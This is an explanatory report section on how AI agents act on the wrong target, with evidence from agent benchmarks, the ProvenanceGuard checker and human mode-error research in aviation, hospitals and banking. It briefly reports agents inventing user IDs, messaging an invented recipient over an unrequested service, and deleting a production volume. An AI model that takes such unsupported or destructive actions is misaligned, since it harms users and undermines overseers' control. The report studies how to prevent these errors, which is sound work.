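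Newer models still have trouble with incomplete requests. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses. They ran 48 tasks with complete instructions and then with parts of the instructions vague or missing, for 20,160 runs in total. When the context was unclear, which includes the entities and sources involved, agents used an average of 66,600 more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) than with complete instructions, but did not succeed more often. Huang and colleagues think some of the extra work may have gone into finding and comparing possible data sources. Their results do not isolate wrong targets, because the context category also covers missing inputs and operating instructions.

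They also estimated how much answering the agents' questions would have helped. No one answered questions during the test, so for each run in which an agent asked one, they substituted the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. By this estimate, answers would have let the agents finish some of the work they had left undone, but most violations of the user's constraints would still have occurred, because an agent usually has no reason to ask about a rule it was never told about.

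Agents still make some errors when the request is clear. The 9.6% error rate for fully named targets suggests this, although some of those requests were vague about the action. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026), a study of agents that operate phone apps by looking at the screen, gives two examples in which the user had explicitly named the target. In one, the agent opened a post with a similar title instead of scrolling until the right one appeared. In the other, the right video was already on the screen, but the agent selected a different one from the same list. Asking the user which item they meant would not have helped in either case, because they had already said.

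### When the answer is already in the records

Sometimes the agent should look the target up rather than guess or ask. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 173 tasks in simulated versions of personal and workplace apps such as Slack, Instagram and Lark (a Chinese messaging and calendar service). The tasks deliberately omit details that people tend to leave out, such as a colleague's user ID, but the agent can recover them from the apps. None of the models reached 50% accuracy overall.

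In one task, the user wanted a colleague named Zhao to host a meeting, and the agent had Zhao's phone number. The calendar tool required her internal user ID, which another tool could look up from the phone number. Weaker models often skipped the lookup and entered either the phone number or an invented ID. In another task, the user asked the agent to message a supervisor, Song Ke, and the context contained Song Ke's Lark ID. The agent instead used WeCom, a different messaging service, and sent the message to a recipient it had invented.

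Wang and colleagues describe these as recurring patterns in a sample of failed runs, but do not say how often each occurred. An invented ID is often less dangerous than a real but mistaken one. If an agent enters Zhao's phone number as a user ID, the calendar tool will probably return an error and create no meeting, because the number is unlikely to be anyone's ID. A valid ID for another colleague named Zhao would produce no error. Software that rejects unknown IDs therefore catches many skipped lookups, but it cannot catch a valid ID that belongs to the wrong person.

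These tasks show, as Babu and Indukuri's comparison could not, that resolving a target first helps when the records contain the answer and the agent has not yet checked them. A gate that required a verified user ID would have forced the agent to look up Zhao, and the agent would not have needed to ask the user.

Even after a lookup, an agent can misread the result. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) studied open-weight models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, mostly on simulated customer-service tasks. The retail tasks use a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders. The failures it lists include confusing which item or order the customer means and, when a tool returns several entities, attributing information to the wrong one. Clarification can fix the first kind of failure, but it does little when the agent understands the customer and then copies a value from the wrong row.

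Saeidi and colleagues do not give a separate rate for either error, and they tested only fairly small models. In one of their examples, an agent asks about the wrong detail. A user asked the agent to message Frank, and the tool returned an error saying that the sender or the recipient did not exist. The agent asked the user to confirm the recipient's name. The user confirmed it and later supplied Frank's phone number and email address, but the message kept failing because the agent had entered the sender's name as "user". In a second run, helper models planned and checked each step, and the agent asked for both names. The user replied that the sender was Grace, and the message went through.

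### Tracing each argument to its source

A program outside the agent can also check the provenance of each part of a tool call, meaning where the information came from. In *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, She, Liang and Kang (2026) describe ProvenanceGuard, a system that intercepts each tool call that could change something and checks it this way before it runs. They call an action misaligned if the user's request and the context do not support it, whether or not it causes harm.

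For every argument $p$ with value $v$ in a proposed call $a$, there must be some piece of evidence $e$ from which the value follows:

$$\forall (p,v) \in a:\ \exists e \in E(q,h):\ \text{DerivedFrom}(p,v,e).$$

Here $E(q,h)$ is the evidence in the user's request $q$ and in the history $h$ of earlier tool calls and their results. The value does not have to appear there word for word. If a user owes two months' rent at $850 a month, a payment of $1,700 passes. A payment of $300 fails if the request was for $30. The rule exempts arguments that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, but the email's recipient still needs a source.

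An agent can trace its target to a source and still be guessing. If the contacts include two people named Alex, for example, both addresses have a source. ProvenanceGuard therefore checks whether the evidence supports only one action. It prompts a language model to list the actions that the request would justify, without showing it the agent's proposed action, so that the proposal doesn't bias the model toward approval. If more than one action qualifies, the system blocks the call. This check resembles Babu and Indukuri's margin, but it counts plausible alternatives instead of comparing scores.

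She, Liang and Kang compared ProvenanceGuard with prompting a model once to judge whether an action was misaligned. They used recorded runs from two existing benchmarks and averaged the results over 11 checker models. The Agent-SafetyBench runs come from tasks where the agent lacks necessary information, and the WorkBench runs contain a broader mix of office errors.

| Recorded runs | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
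|---|---|---|
| Misaligned runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench (148 runs) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned runs missed, WorkBench (62 runs) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Aligned runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench (34 runs) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs stopped, WorkBench (326 runs) | 31.2% | 13.0% |

On these runs, ProvenanceGuard stopped roughly one good run in seven, compared with more than half for Babu and Indukuri's gate. The tests are too different to rank the two methods, and "misaligned" here includes wrong tools as well as wrong targets. But the result suggests that a check can catch most unsupported actions while letting most sound ones through.

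The evidence on needless stops is thin. Only 34 runs in the first benchmark were definitely aligned, and She and colleagues warn against reading too much into the lack of a significant difference there. Some successful WorkBench runs may have begun with an ambiguous request, in which case stopping them was not a mistake. ProvenanceGuard also needs the agent's plan, which neither benchmark recorded, so GPT-5 reconstructed it from the actions. If the plan misreads the request, an action can fit the plan and still be wrong.

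The check averaged 3.6 language model calls and cost about one cent per case with commercial models, compared with 0.3 cents for the single prompt. It took 2.9 seconds with one fast model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on the researchers' own hardware. This delay seems acceptable before a consequential action.

Tracing arguments to their sources would catch some of the errors described above and miss others. An invented user ID has no source, so it should fail. Zhao's phone number has a source, but ProvenanceGuard also checks whether arguments suit the tool according to its documentation, and a phone number is not a user ID. The volume ID in the PocketOS deletion would have passed the tracing test if it had appeared in the result of an earlier command, even though the agent was wrong about which environments the volume served.

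The test does not cover implicit context. In `kubectl delete namespace orders`, the namespace comes from the user's request, but the cluster is not an argument, so there is no cluster value to trace.

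## What does research on mode errors say about hidden context?

Mode errors are mistakes people make when they miss a setting that changes what a command does. Psychologists and engineers studied them long before AI agents existed, mostly in text editors and aircraft cockpits. Their research explains why people miss these settings, and some of their remedies also suit agents. It also suggests that naming the target helps little when the name comes from memory instead of the system's current state.

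### Two kinds of slip

A slip is an action that a person performs without intending it. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), the psychologist Donald Norman sorted about 1,000 recorded slips by their presumed cause. Two of his categories, mode errors and description errors, often lead to the right action on the wrong thing.

In a mode error, a person misjudges which state the system is in. The name comes from text editors in which the same keys either enter text or give commands, depending on the mode. In one experimental editor, typing "edit" in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and the usual means of undoing the damage. Norman notes that in such cases the person's intention and execution are both sound, and only their view of the situation is wrong.

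In a description error, the person specifies the intended object too loosely, so another object also fits. One person in Norman's collection threw a dirty T-shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which was in a different room. Another put the sugar bowl's lid on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size.

An agent that emails the wrong Alex has made something like a description error, while one that deletes from the wrong cluster has made a mode error. A 2007 Georgia Tech lecture slide gives an almost identical example of a mode error, deleting a file while in the wrong directory.

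Naming the target affects description errors and mode errors differently. Having to say "the laundry basket in the bedroom" would rule out the toilet. But a person who is wrong about the mode will describe the mode they think they are in. Norman's later design rules, which O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules* summarises, also treat the errors separately. They recommend better feedback about the system's state for mode errors and a better configuration of the system for description errors.

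A slip can have several causes at once. For example, one man picked up his ringing office phone and bellowed "Come in." Norman lists this as a mode error but accepts that a strong habit may simply have taken over.

### When a setting becomes a mode

Jef Raskin, an interface designer, gave a two-part definition of a modal interface in his book *The Humane Interface* (2000). An interface is modal with respect to a particular gesture, such as a keystroke, if both of these are true:

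- The user's attention is not on the current state of the interface.
- The interface will respond to the gesture in one of several ways, depending on that state.

The first condition depends on the user and can change from minute to minute, while the second depends on the software. Caps Lock becomes a mode when the person who pressed it stops thinking about capitals and starts thinking about the next sentence. By the same definition, the current cluster is not a mode for the engineer who has just selected it, but it is for a colleague or an agent that later types a command on the same machine.

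People usually remember a mode they have just set on purpose, because setting it took some attention. They have no such memory if they set it by accident, if someone else set it, or if the system changed it. They can then learn of the change only from a signal, which they have no particular reason to look for.

### Autopilots that change their own mode

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied this problem in airliners with computerised cockpits. Pilots can program a flight management system to fly the plane from takeoff through landing, and the system gives them at least five ways to change altitude. Sarter and Woods use "mode awareness" to mean the ability to keep track of what such a system is doing and anticipate what it will do next.

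Researchers collected accounts of surprises from experienced airline pilots and watched other pilots retrain from older aircraft. They then had 20 airline pilots fly a simulated mission with events that would reveal whether the pilots understood the active modes. When the pilots had to abort a takeoff, 13 of the 20 did not realise that the autothrottle, which sets engine thrust automatically, was controlling the thrust, so they did not disconnect it. Only four pilots handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said he had just been trying to follow standard procedure.

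Knowing how the modes worked was not always enough. In the debriefing, 15% of the pilots could describe the settings that had been active during the takeoff but had not used this knowledge when they needed it. The figures come from rare, time-critical situations, so they do not measure how often pilots lose track of modes on ordinary flights.

Automation that changes its own mode makes the problem worse. With older devices, the mode changed only when the operator did something, and losing track of it did no harm until the operator acted. A flight management system can change mode when the plane reaches a preset altitude, or to keep the pilot from putting the plane into an unsafe configuration. The system can therefore end up in the wrong mode without the pilot touching anything, and the pilot's mistake is then failing to intervene.

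The effect of an input can also depend on conditions that the pilot is not thinking about. Sarter and Woods describe a crash at Bangalore in which the pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the plane was within 200 feet of the previous target altitude, the selection also activated a mode in which the engines went to idle and the plane kept up its speed by descending steeply. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the plane was so close to the previous target. Since he expected no mode change, he may not have been watching the mode display closely. The crew discovered the problem ten seconds before impact.

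### The Strasbourg crash

On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flying from Lyon hit a mountain at night while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. *Airbus A320-111*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains how the autopilot's controls could have led the crew into a mode error. Pilots could specify a descent as either an angle or a rate. They set both with the same knob, pressed it to switch between them, and read both in the same window.

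| Active mode | Display at the time | Display after the later change | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight path angle | -3.3 | -3.3 | Descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees |
| Vertical speed | -33 | -3300 | Descend at 3,300 feet per minute |

The captain had mentioned an angle of 3.3 degrees when he briefed the approach. The plane instead descended at 3,300 feet per minute, about four times the normal rate of roughly 800, and struck the mountain about 45 seconds after the descent began.

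Investigators never proved that the crew had confused the modes. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), part of the official French report, they could not establish the reason for the steep descent "with any degree of certainty". The Commission thought it "quite probable" that the crew had either misunderstood the vertical mode or set the wrong value, and "very improbable" that the control panel had malfunctioned. According to the FAA's slightly more confident account, the investigators considered the mode mistake "highly probable".

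A label near the digits showed the active mode the whole time. The crew also missed other signs, including the plane's nose-down attitude and increasing speed. The Commission lists several reasons for this. The two pilots communicated little and did few cross-checks. A late change of plan had left them busy lining up with the runway. The plane also had no ground proximity warning system, which would have given them a last chance to notice the danger. The ambiguous digits were at most one cause among several.

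The captain had named the right target, and if asked just before the descent began, he would presumably have said "3.3 degrees" again. But no one compared his words with what the autopilot was about to do. Sarter and Woods point out that pilots say the two kinds of value quite differently, as in "two thousand five hundred feet" and "two-point-five degrees", even though they looked almost the same on the display. If one of the pilots had read the autopilot's setting aloud as "3,300 feet per minute", the error would have been much easier to catch.

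### The classic remedies

One way to prevent mode errors is to remove the modes. If a command means the same thing in every state, nobody can get it wrong by misjudging the state. This argument needs no experiment, but it covers only mode errors, since a person can still enter the wrong value. Modes are also hard to eliminate. Sellen, Kurtenbach and Buxton (1992), in *The Prevention of Mode Errors Through Sensory Feedback*, note that even the Macintosh, which people called modeless, had them. Typing could rename a selected file, but usually did little when no file was selected. Sarter and Woods recommend reducing the number of modes in cockpits, but acknowledge that customers' varied demands push designers to add more.

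Signaling the mode where users are already paying attention can reduce mode errors. Sellen and colleagues cite an experiment by Andrew Monk (1986) in which playing a different keystroke sound in each mode cut mode errors by a third. They tested a visual signal with 12 experts and 12 novices in vi, a text editor with separate modes for inserting text and for moving around the document. A second task on another computer kept interrupting the participants. Turning the whole screen dark pink in insert mode reduced errors, but it did not help people resume editing faster after an interruption.

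**Making the user hold the mode.** In some conditions of the same experiment, participants had to hold down a foot pedal while inserting text. The pedal explained 11.0–15.6% of the variation in mode errors, compared with 4.1–4.8% for the pink screen, and it did speed up the return to editing. A second experiment, with 15 experts, compared this pedal with one that stayed in insert mode after a single press. On a conservative count of errors, the single-press pedal was no better than the keyboard, while the held pedal was better than both. The benefit therefore came from actively holding the mode, not just from using a foot.

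The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) called for the A320 to display its descent targets unambiguously, in their usual units. The two extra zeros in the new display partly did this, and it is hard to see how they could make confusion more likely. But neither the Commission nor the FAA cites a test of the new display. The change affected only what pilots saw. They still did not have to enter a unit, so the autopilot could not detect when a pilot meant degrees.

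A stronger remedy is a forcing function, which stops the user from continuing until they correct a problem. Sarter and Woods object that it usually requires the system to infer what the user intends. A system that cannot do this would have to question almost every action and would often interrupt at the wrong time. Naming the target helps answer this objection because software can compare the stated target with the resolved one without inferring intent.

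### Do agents make mode errors?

An agent that works from earlier tool results is acting on a remembered state, much like a pilot who set a mode some minutes ago. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Aegis* that agents working with files often lost track of their current directory and carried out operations in the wrong place, which amounts to a mode error. These errors accounted for 23% of the failures on file tasks with GPT-4.1, 29% with GPT-4.1 mini and 10% with o3.

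Song and colleagues then changed the tool for switching directories so that its response confirmed the new directory and listed its contents. The agent could read its location from the last result instead of working it out from a series of moves. With GPT-4.1, failures of this kind fell from three to one across 30 tasks. This is weak evidence because the numbers are tiny, and the researchers changed other tools at the same time and designed the changes using the same 30 tasks. The models are also well behind current ones.

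Few studies apply the research on modes directly to agents. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of public incidents with coding agents, uses it mainly to understand the people who supervise the agents. An agent may read a request, choose an operation and run it while the supervisor sees a single turn in a chat window. The supervisor is then in a similar position to the pilots in the simulator, because the agent can change a setting that the supervisor never touched.

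Agents differ from pilots in three ways that affect the remedies.

A pilot's display stays current even if nobody reads it, but an agent has only its context, the text that the model can read at a given moment. A line such as "current cluster: test" stays unchanged after someone switches to production. *Aegis* would not solve this problem, because its tool reports only the agent's own changes.

An agent can also query the state just before it acts, which usually takes one short tool call, but agents do not always do this. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) lists guessing instead of using tools among agents' typical failures, along with forgetting results they have already obtained. Even when an agent does query the state, the state may change before it acts. *A Comprehensive Study of Implementation Bugs in Multi-modal Agents* (2026) traces some inapplicable actions to changes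 in the environment around the time that the agent observes it or acts.

An agent does not get tired or bored. People monitor a system less well after it has worked reliably for a long time, whereas software can repeat the same check a thousand times. But irrelevant information can still distract a language model. Song and colleagues found that models failed at simple comparisons and calculations in the middle of a task, then did them correctly when given only the relevant information.

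Models can even contradict a state they have just been shown. In one example from *EnvSimBench* (2026), a test in which models predicted the effects of tool calls, DeepSeek-V3.2 was told that a task was in progress and asked what would happen if someone marked it as completed. It predicted that nothing would change. On the same example, Gemini 3.1 Pro invented an unmet dependency. The models were simulating a system and not acting in one, so this is only indirect evidence about agents. It is still a reason to have ordinary software compare the stated target with the current state, instead of relying on the model to notice a difference.

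### Which remedies suit agents

Removing the mode suits agents better than people, because people find it tedious to name the cluster in every command, while an agent can add the few extra words with almost no effort.

Displaying the state also works if the software that runs the action supplies it at the time of the action. A description given at the start of a long session could make things worse, because the agent may still trust it after it is outdated.

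An agent has no direct equivalent of holding down a pedal, since it feels no physical effort that would indicate the mode. But a setting can lapse when nobody is maintaining it. For example, an agent could get access to production for a single command, after which the setting would return to test. This would protect the next user from a forgotten setting, though the pedal experiments do not show that it would make an agent more aware of the current setting.

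The experts in those experiments also often pressed Escape to make sure they were out of insert mode, which was harmless if they already were. An agent could likewise select the test cluster immediately before a deletion, whatever the current selection. This works only if repeating the selection is harmless. On the A320, the same button switched the mode in both directions, so a pilot who pressed it to be sure could have switched out of the right mode. Changing a shared setting also creates a hidden mode for whoever uses it next, which is another reason to name the cluster in the command.

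A label showing what kind of thing an identifier refers to serves the same purpose as a unit on a number. In the PocketOS deletion, the volume ID did not indicate an environment, just as "-33" did not indicate feet per minute. Adding "production" to the approval prompt, like adding the zeros to the cockpit display, would help only someone who read it. If the tool instead required the agent to enter the environment along with the ID, software could reject a mismatch.

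Having to name the target might also make an agent more careful. Sarter and Woods warn researchers measuring pilots' awareness against pausing a simulation to ask questions, because the questions can bring to mind knowledge the pilots would not otherwise have used. The same effect could help prevent errors. For an agent, the question would have to prompt a new lookup, since an answer based on an old result would repeat the same mistake.

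## Do people make fewer errors when they must name the target?

Doctors enter fewer orders for the wrong patient when they must first type in some of the patient's details. In a randomised trial, this step cut the odds of an error by 40%, while a single click to confirm a displayed name cut them by only 16%. Air traffic control and banking have similar procedures, but the evidence about their effects is much weaker.

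### Counting orders for the wrong patient

When a clinician orders a drug or a test in an electronic record system, the order applies to whichever patient's record is open. The open record is implicit context, like the current cluster in a kubectl command. Mistakes about which record is open can be serious. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a clinician who mistook a newborn for his mother and ordered psychiatric drugs for him. In another case, staff let a patient in cardiac arrest die because they had opened the record of someone else, who had a "do not resuscitate" order.

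Hospitals long underestimated how often such errors happen. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, voluntary reports had suggested that an average hospital had nine wrong-patient orders a year. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, looked instead for a pattern that these errors leave in the ordering system. Their retract-and-reorder measure counts an event when both of these things happen:

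- A clinician places an order for one patient and cancels it within 10 minutes.
- The same clinician places the order for a different patient within the next 10 minutes.

Researchers telephoned clinicians soon after these events to find out how many were real errors. They confirmed that 170 of 223 events were wrong-patient orders (76.2%, 95% confidence interval 70.6% to 81.9%). Some of the others were coincidences. For example, a clinician might cancel a duplicate order and then happen to place the same order for another patient.

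Using the measure, Adelman and colleagues estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia puts the rate at 58 per 100,000 orders and adds that one clinician in six made such an error that year. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) found a similar rate in a much larger count. In *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, they report 11,537 events among 21.4 million orders in 2018, or about 54 per 100,000, although they allowed up to 30 minutes for the cancellation.

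The retract-and-reorder measure misses errors that reach the patient and errors that someone else catches. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) cites a study in which pharmacists cancelled nearly half of the mistaken medication orders. The measure would not have counted those, because it requires the same clinician to cancel and re-enter the order. Spector and colleagues defend using near misses, arguing that they have the same causes as harmful errors and can be up to 100 times as common, so a trial can collect enough of them to detect a difference.

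That defence needs one more assumption. Write $p$ for the chance that an order goes to the wrong patient, and $c$ for the share of those orders that the clinician catches and re-enters in time. Apart from false alarms, the measure tracks

$$p \times c.$$

A remedy that lowers the measure by 40% has lowered $p$ by 40% only if $c$ stays the same. A doctor who has just typed a patient's initials might trust the order more and check it less afterward, which would lower $c$ and make the remedy look more effective than it is.

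### One click or a few keystrokes

Adelman and colleagues tested two remedies between December 2010 and June 2011. They randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to three groups, and the trial covered 901,776 ordering sessions. One group ordered as usual. The second group saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to confirm them. The third had to re-enter the patient's initials, sex and age before they could use the order screen.

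Compared with ordering as usual, the click gave an odds ratio of 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.98), and re-entry gave 0.60 (0.50 to 0.71). The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. If $p_0$ is the chance of a wrong-patient order without a check and $p_1$ is the chance with re-entry, then

$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} = 0.60 \times \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

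For events this rare, the odds are almost the same as the probability, so $p_1$ is about $0.60 \times p_0$. Applying the odds ratios to the earlier rate of 58 per 100,000 gives only a rough, illustrative estimate of the effect, because that rate comes from 2009 and not from the trial's control group.

| Step before ordering | Wrong-patient orders per 100,000 | Errors avoided | Range implied by the confidence interval |
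|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58 | – | – |
| One click to confirm | 49 | 9 | 1 to 16 |
| Re-entering initials, sex and age | 35 | 23 | 17 to 29 |

False alarms probably make both remedies look less effective than they were, because neither could have prevented flagged events that were not errors. If about 24% of flagged events were false alarms, a 40% fall in all flagged events would mean a fall of about 52% in real errors.

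Even so, re-entry prevented fewer than half of the measured errors. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016), a report from a hospital in the Bronx, estimates that Adelman's re-entry step added 6.6 seconds per session. A later trial in New York recorded about 2.7 orders per session. At that rate, re-entry would add about 68 hours of work per 100,000 orders, or roughly three hours for each wrong order avoided.

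The Bronx hospital tried a similar step in its emergency department, where clinicians had to enter the patient's initials and year of birth. Software compared the entry with the open record, allowed one correction in case of a typing mistake, and blocked the order if the second entry was also wrong. Events fell from about six a week to four, a drop of 35%. This is weak evidence because the pilot lasted only eight weeks and had no control group, but the result is close to Adelman's. The step took 6.2 seconds at first, and 4.0 seconds for clinicians who knew the system. During testing, the software failed to show the prompt for some orders, which then went through unchecked.

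Clinicians at that hospital told the researchers that they often noticed they had the wrong patient before they typed anything, so the interruption may have helped more than the software's comparison. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (2015) supports this interpretation. Clinicians in five emergency departments had to confirm the patient's identity after a compulsory 2.5-second delay, but did not have to re-enter anything. Wrong-patient orders fell by 30%, more than with the click in Adelman's trial but less than with re-entry. The study was not randomised, and emergency departments differ from other wards, but pausing to look at the name may account for much of the benefit of re-entry.

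Two years later, the error rate was still 24.8% lower than before the pause was introduced, so clinicians had not learned to ignore the prompt. They spent an average of 4.2 seconds on it, or about 2.1 minutes per shift according to NEJM Journal Watch. That adds up to 1.5 hours of physicians' time for each event prevented.

### Interruptions and the one-record limit

Interviews soon after wrong-patient orders suggested that most of these errors came from interruptions. Spector and colleagues report that interruptions accounted for 80.6% of them, while clicking on the name next to the intended one in a list, which many experts had thought was the main cause, accounted for 10.6%. A doctor who is writing an order may open another patient's record to answer a nurse's question, then resume ordering with that second record still open. This is a mode error, and re-entry suits it well because the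 doctor usually still has the right patient in mind, so the initials the doctor types will probably not match the open record.

In 2016, US safety guidance recommended limiting clinicians to one open record at a time, based mostly on expert opinion. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019) tested this in a randomised trial with 3,356 clinicians and 12.1 million orders. Clinicians limited to one record had 90.7 wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, compared with 88.0 for those who could open four. The odds ratio was 1.03 (confidence interval 0.90 to 1.20), so the limit is unlikely to have cut errors by much more than a tenth.

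The limit may have failed because orders still go to whichever record is open. A doctor who has to close one record to open another can still come back from an interruption and order in the wrong one. The groups also differed less than the trial's design suggests, because clinicians who were allowed four records had only one open in 66.2% of their sessions. The trial therefore shows that imposing the limit did not help, but it is weaker evidence on whether having several records open is itself risky. However, the two groups' error rates were also almost the same in emergency departments, where clinicians in the four-record group had several records open in about two-thirds of sessions. *Limiting the number of open charts does not impact wrong patient order* also found no significant reduction in wrong-patient orders when emergency departments lowered the limit from four records to two.

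Southern, Applebaum and colleagues (2019), in *Clinician Experience of Electronic Health Record Configurations Displaying 1 vs 4 Records*, surveyed the trial's participants and found that 42.7% of those limited to one record were satisfied, compared with 96.2% of those allowed four. Some had found ways around the limit, such as logging in as a colleague, using several computers or giving orders aloud. Only 43.2% of eligible clinicians responded, and the survey did not measure how often they did these things. Such workarounds are still risky, because an order placed under a colleague's login is recorded under the wrong clinician's name, and a spoken order leaves someone else to choose the record.

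Clinicians may have lost less time than they thought. TechTarget's *Restricted EHR Configuration Does Not Improve Clinician Efficiency, Study Finds* reports that a further study of the same trial found no difference in measured efficiency. But people work around rules that feel slow, even when the rules don't actually slow them down.

Weatherford and colleagues explain that the revised US guidance drops the one-record limit because the limit did not reduce errors and seemed to create new hazards. Their summary of the new recommendations includes photographs, barcodes and biometric checks such as palm scans, but not re-entry of identifiers. Columbia notes, however, that Adelman's trial had led the guidance to recommend entering a patient's initials before signing an order.

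### Making patients easier to tell apart

Re-entering a patient's details cannot help much when another patient has the same ones. Many hospitals used to give newborns temporary names such as Babygirl Jackson, Babygirl Johnson and Babygirl Jones. These babies have the same initials and sex and almost the same age, so a doctor could re-enter the details correctly for one while ordering for another.

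Adelman and other colleagues tested names for newborns that included the mother's first name, such as Wendysgirl Jackson and Catherinesgirl Jones. After a 50-bed newborn intensive care unit adopted these names, the odds of a wrong-patient order were 36% lower. The study compared periods before and after the change, so something else may have contributed, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio was wide (0.42 to 0.97). Still, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required distinct names for newborns since January 2019. *Evaluating serial strategies for preventing wrong-patient orders in the NICU* (Adelman, Aschner and Schechter, 2017) reports that combining distinct names with re-entry reduced wrong-patient errors by 61.1%.

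A distinct name helps only if people can see the part that differs. *Effect of an Alternative Newborn Naming Strategy on Wrong-Patient Errors* (2020) reports that the header in one common record system has room for about 17 characters, so it cut "Washington, Marthasboy" to "Washington, Marth", which could also be the mother, Martha Washington. Three hospitals therefore moved the baby's sex to the front of the first name, as in "BoyMartha". The error rate roughly halved, but it had already been falling, and the researchers found no statistically significant effect of the new names. They had only 85 events to analyze, and two of the 115 clinicians accounted for 53 of them.

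Photographs address the same problem without relying on names. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied 2.6 million orders in a Boston emergency department that had begun photographing patients at registration. There were 133 events per 100,000 orders when the record displayed a photograph and 186 when it did not. After adjustment for differences such as how ill the patients were, the odds ratio was 0.57. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found an odds ratio of 0.60 at a group of children's hospitals.

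These effects are as large as the effect of re-entry, and the doctor does not have to type or click anything. But neither study assigned photographs at random. The most seriously ill patients in Boston were less likely to have a photograph, as were intensive-care patients in the children's hospitals. Both studies adjusted for these differences but could not measure everything that might matter, such as how often someone interrupted the doctor. Columbia has completed a randomised trial, listed as *A Randomized Controlled Trial Evaluating the Effectiveness of Displaying Patient Photographs*. However, Weatherford and colleagues base the new recommendation on the two non-randomised studies and a simulation in which participants recognised wrong-patient errors sooner when the records had photographs.

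### When someone else makes the comparison

Re-entry only compares what the doctor types with the open record, so it cannot show that the record belongs to the patient in the bed. To check that, many hospitals print a barcode on each patient's wristband and have staff scan it before giving a drug or taking blood. Weatherford and colleagues cite an analysis in which blood samples labelled with the wrong patient's name were less than a third as common at sites with electronic identification as at sites using manual methods.

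Scanning can also fail, because staff sometimes scan a copy of the wristband away from the bedside. The software then matches the order to the copy, but nobody has checked the patient. A palm scan is harder to bypass because it requires the patient's hand.

In air traffic control, a pilot repeats a controller's instruction along with the aircraft's call sign, and the controller listens to this readback for differences. If a pilot answers an instruction meant for another aircraft with a similar call sign, the readback gives the controller a chance to notice before the wrong plane changes altitude.

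It would be hard to measure how many errors readback prevents, because no regulator would suspend it on half of all flights for comparison. Readback can miss an error when the pilot repeats what they expected to hear and the controller, who expects to hear the correct instruction, doesn't notice the difference. It also checks only what the pilot says, so a pilot can repeat an altitude correctly and then set the wrong one. The crew near Strasbourg may have made a similar error, briefing the right descent but setting the wrong one.

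UK banks used to send transfers using an account number and branch code, without checking whether the account belonged to the person the payer named. Under Confirmation of Payee, the payer's bank asks the receiving bank whether the name matches the account before the money leaves. If the name doesn't match or is only close, the payer gets a warning but can usually go ahead. In this report's terms, the payer names the target, and the banks resolve the account number to its holder and compare the two.

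According to *Pay.UK discusses the evolution of Confirmation of Payee with tell money*, Confirmation of Payee was originally meant to prevent accidentally misdirected payments, although banks now also use it against fraud. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Anti-fraud tool Confirmation of Payee expanded to hundreds of more firms* (2024) reports more than 2.5 billion checks since 2020. That figure shows how widely banks can apply such a check, but not how many errors it prevents. The trade publication Vixio reports that the regulator found fewer accidentally misdirected payments. This is some evidence of a benefit, but it comes from the regulator's response to a consultation about a scheme it had ordered itself.

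A fall in fraud also can't show whether payee checks work, because several policies changed at around the same time. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) assesses the rules on reimbursing victims and the publication of banks' fraud figures, so any effect it finds is not evidence for payee checks. Name checks are also weaker against fraud than against typing errors, because a fraudster can persuade a victim to enter the real name on the fraudster's account, which will pass the check.

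Since October 2025, EU law has required banks in the euro area to offer a similar comparison before a customer authorises a transfer. A separate EU rule requires the authentication code for an online payment to be tied to the specific amount and payee, so the code stops working if either changes after the customer approves the payment. This keeps the executed target the same as the resolved target. The two can still differ when software checks the current cluster and someone switches it before the command runs.

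### What may not carry over to agents

Re-entry, barcodes, readback and payee checks all compare two separate indications of the target. The click in Adelman's trial had the smallest effect, and it required no second indication, since the doctor could confirm the name without reading it. Photographs fit this pattern only loosely, because the doctor doesn't enter anything, but can compare the face on the screen with their memory of a patient they have just seen.

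The comparison is useful only if the two indications of the target come from different sources. An interrupted doctor supplies a separate source almost automatically, because they still remember the right patient while the wrong record is on the screen, but an agent may not. Suppose a user asks an agent to clear the test cluster while the current context is production, and the deletion tool requires the cluster's name. If the agent takes the name from the user's request, it enters "test", and software can detect the mismatch. If it copies the name from the current context, it enters "production", and the software finds no mismatch. A language model can fill in the field just as fluently either way, and the completed field does not show which source it used.

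A doctor could also copy the patient's initials from the top of the screen, but that requires looking at the name, which may be enough to reveal the mistake. A model can copy a cluster's name correctly and still go ahead with the action, even when the name conflicts with the request.

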